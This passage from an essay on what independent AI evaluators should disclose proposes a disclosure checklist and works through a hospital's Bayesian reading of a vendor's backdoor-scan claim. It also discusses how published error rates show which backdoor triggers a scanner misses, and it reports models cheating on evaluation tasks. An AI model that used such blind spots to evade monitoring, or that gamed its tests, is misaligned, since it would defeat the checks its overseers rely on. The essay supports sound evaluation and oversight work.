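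*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators share enough for others to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, replicate it. McCaslin and colleagues also want to make replication easier, but they acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not be enough if the developer tested a private version of the model. In that case, the report could at least state that nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

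### A short disclosure list

The following list combines the most useful items from these standards with the missing ones. No standards body has adopted it.

1. The claim, the exact model version and the dates of testing.
2. The access the evaluators received and any they asked for and did not get, item by item: safeguards off, written reasoning, output probabilities, activations, gradients, fine-tuning, earlier checkpoints and internal documents.
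3. Which of these items the result depended on.
4. What the evaluators knew beforehand, such as a trigger, a suspected behaviour or the correct answers, and whether they used it to choose methods or settings.
5. The number of staff and working days, the number of attempts, the computing budget, and whether results were still changing when the budget ran out.
6. How many flawed and sound models the evaluators had tried the method on, what the flaws were, and how many of each group it flagged.
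7. The least access anyone would need to repeat the work, and the results of any attempt with less.
8. Who paid, who could change or block the text, and what they removed.
9. Which changes to the system would make the result out of date.

A report must disclose the token budget because it can affect a result as much as access does. OpenAI cites cybersecurity tests in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the larger budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score that is still rising as a lower bound on the model's ability. A reader who doesn't know the budget can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability or a test that ended too early.

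The reader also needs to know how the evaluators counted cheating, because that choice changed METR's estimates for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Disqualifying successes that came from cheating reduced GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

Suppose the hospital's vendor publishes this sentence:

> Independent experts with extensive access to our chatbot found no evidence of backdoors.

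The hospital cannot discount it, because "extensive access" could mean anything from a month of free queries to a copy of the weights. The vendor could have written:

> In October, two evaluators who had the model's files spent ten working days running a trigger scanner on version 3.2. The scanner flagged nothing. It had previously caught 30 of 40 models with planted trigger phrases and wrongly flagged 2 of 40 clean ones.

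The hospital can now put a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5% into Bayes' rule. With a 10% prior, the clean scan leaves a 2.8% risk of a backdoor, provided any backdoor uses a trigger phrase like those in the test models. If the hospital thinks half of plausible backdoors have triggers the scanner can't find, such as a conversation topic, the risk is 6.8%. The hospital can also see that its own auditor, who has only a customer account, could not repeat the scan on version 3.3.

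The new sentence still leaves out whether the vendor refused any requests or could edit the findings. A second sentence could cover both: "We declined to share the training data, and we could remove confidential details from the evaluators' report but removed none." This doesn't change the calculation, but the hospital would learn that nobody outside the company searched the data for poisoned examples.

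### Whether disclosure helps attackers or competitors

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details of an evaluation private. Publishing the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards would make them available to everyone, and published test questions can leak into later training data. UK AISI's account of a discussion among members of the international network describes a tension between being open about methods and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities, and says that what evaluators should share is still an open question. The Canadian guidance, however, makes maximum transparency the default.

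This objection is strong for the contents of a test but weak for most facts about access. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that evaluators had 20 working days, read the model's reasoning and could not fine-tune it. A developer can also describe a dangerous test without publishing it. Reed and colleagues suggest giving one example question, redacted if necessary, which would show readers what kind of knowledge the test covers without revealing the rest.

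Error rates are harder to disclose safely, because they can reveal a blind spot. If a report shows that a scanner caught 30 of 40 models with trigger phrases and none of ten with subject triggers, an attacker learns which kind to use. Anyone who can download the scanner could discover this anyway, and Kerckhoffs's argument about ciphers applies to scanners too. For a private monitoring system, though, secrecy may allow time for a repair. The evaluator could delay publishing that part of the report, as security researchers often do with software flaws, and say that it has left something out.

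Another solution, proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, is for the developer to give details that have to stay secret to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues counted a criterion as met when a developer had done this. It is a sensible compromise, but the reader is still relying on someone else's access. A statement that the institute "reviewed the methods and found them sound" would be as vague as the vendor's first sentence, so the institute should disclose what it saw and whether it reran anything.

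A similar distinction applies to trade secrets. A rival could learn from a company's training data or the scoring rules for its training tasks, but would learn little from being told that evaluators read a random sample of 150 of those rules. Having evaluators work on site with company laptops can protect the material during the evaluation, although Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine the assessment's independence.

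Confidentiality becomes a problem for readers when the company alone decides what it covers. OpenAI's list of facts to report applies "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and doesn't require omissions to be marked. Staufer and colleagues point out that redaction is a familiar way to protect sensitive information, and a visible redaction at least shows readers where to be cautious. If a company won't disclose whether evaluators could fine-tune its model, the report could state this and give the reason, and the evaluators could confirm that the reason is genuine. A hospital reading the report would then grade the result as if the evaluators could not fine-tune the model.

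A more ordinary objection, which Staufer and colleagues concede, is that fuller reporting takes time from auditors who often have too little, especially in small organisations. Most of the list above would take an hour or two to complete, since evaluators already know how long they worked and what they could do. The exception is the error rates, which require a collection of flawed and sound models and can take more resources than the audit itself. An evaluator without those resources could write "we have not tested this method on models with known flaws", which would help readers decide how far to trust a clean result.
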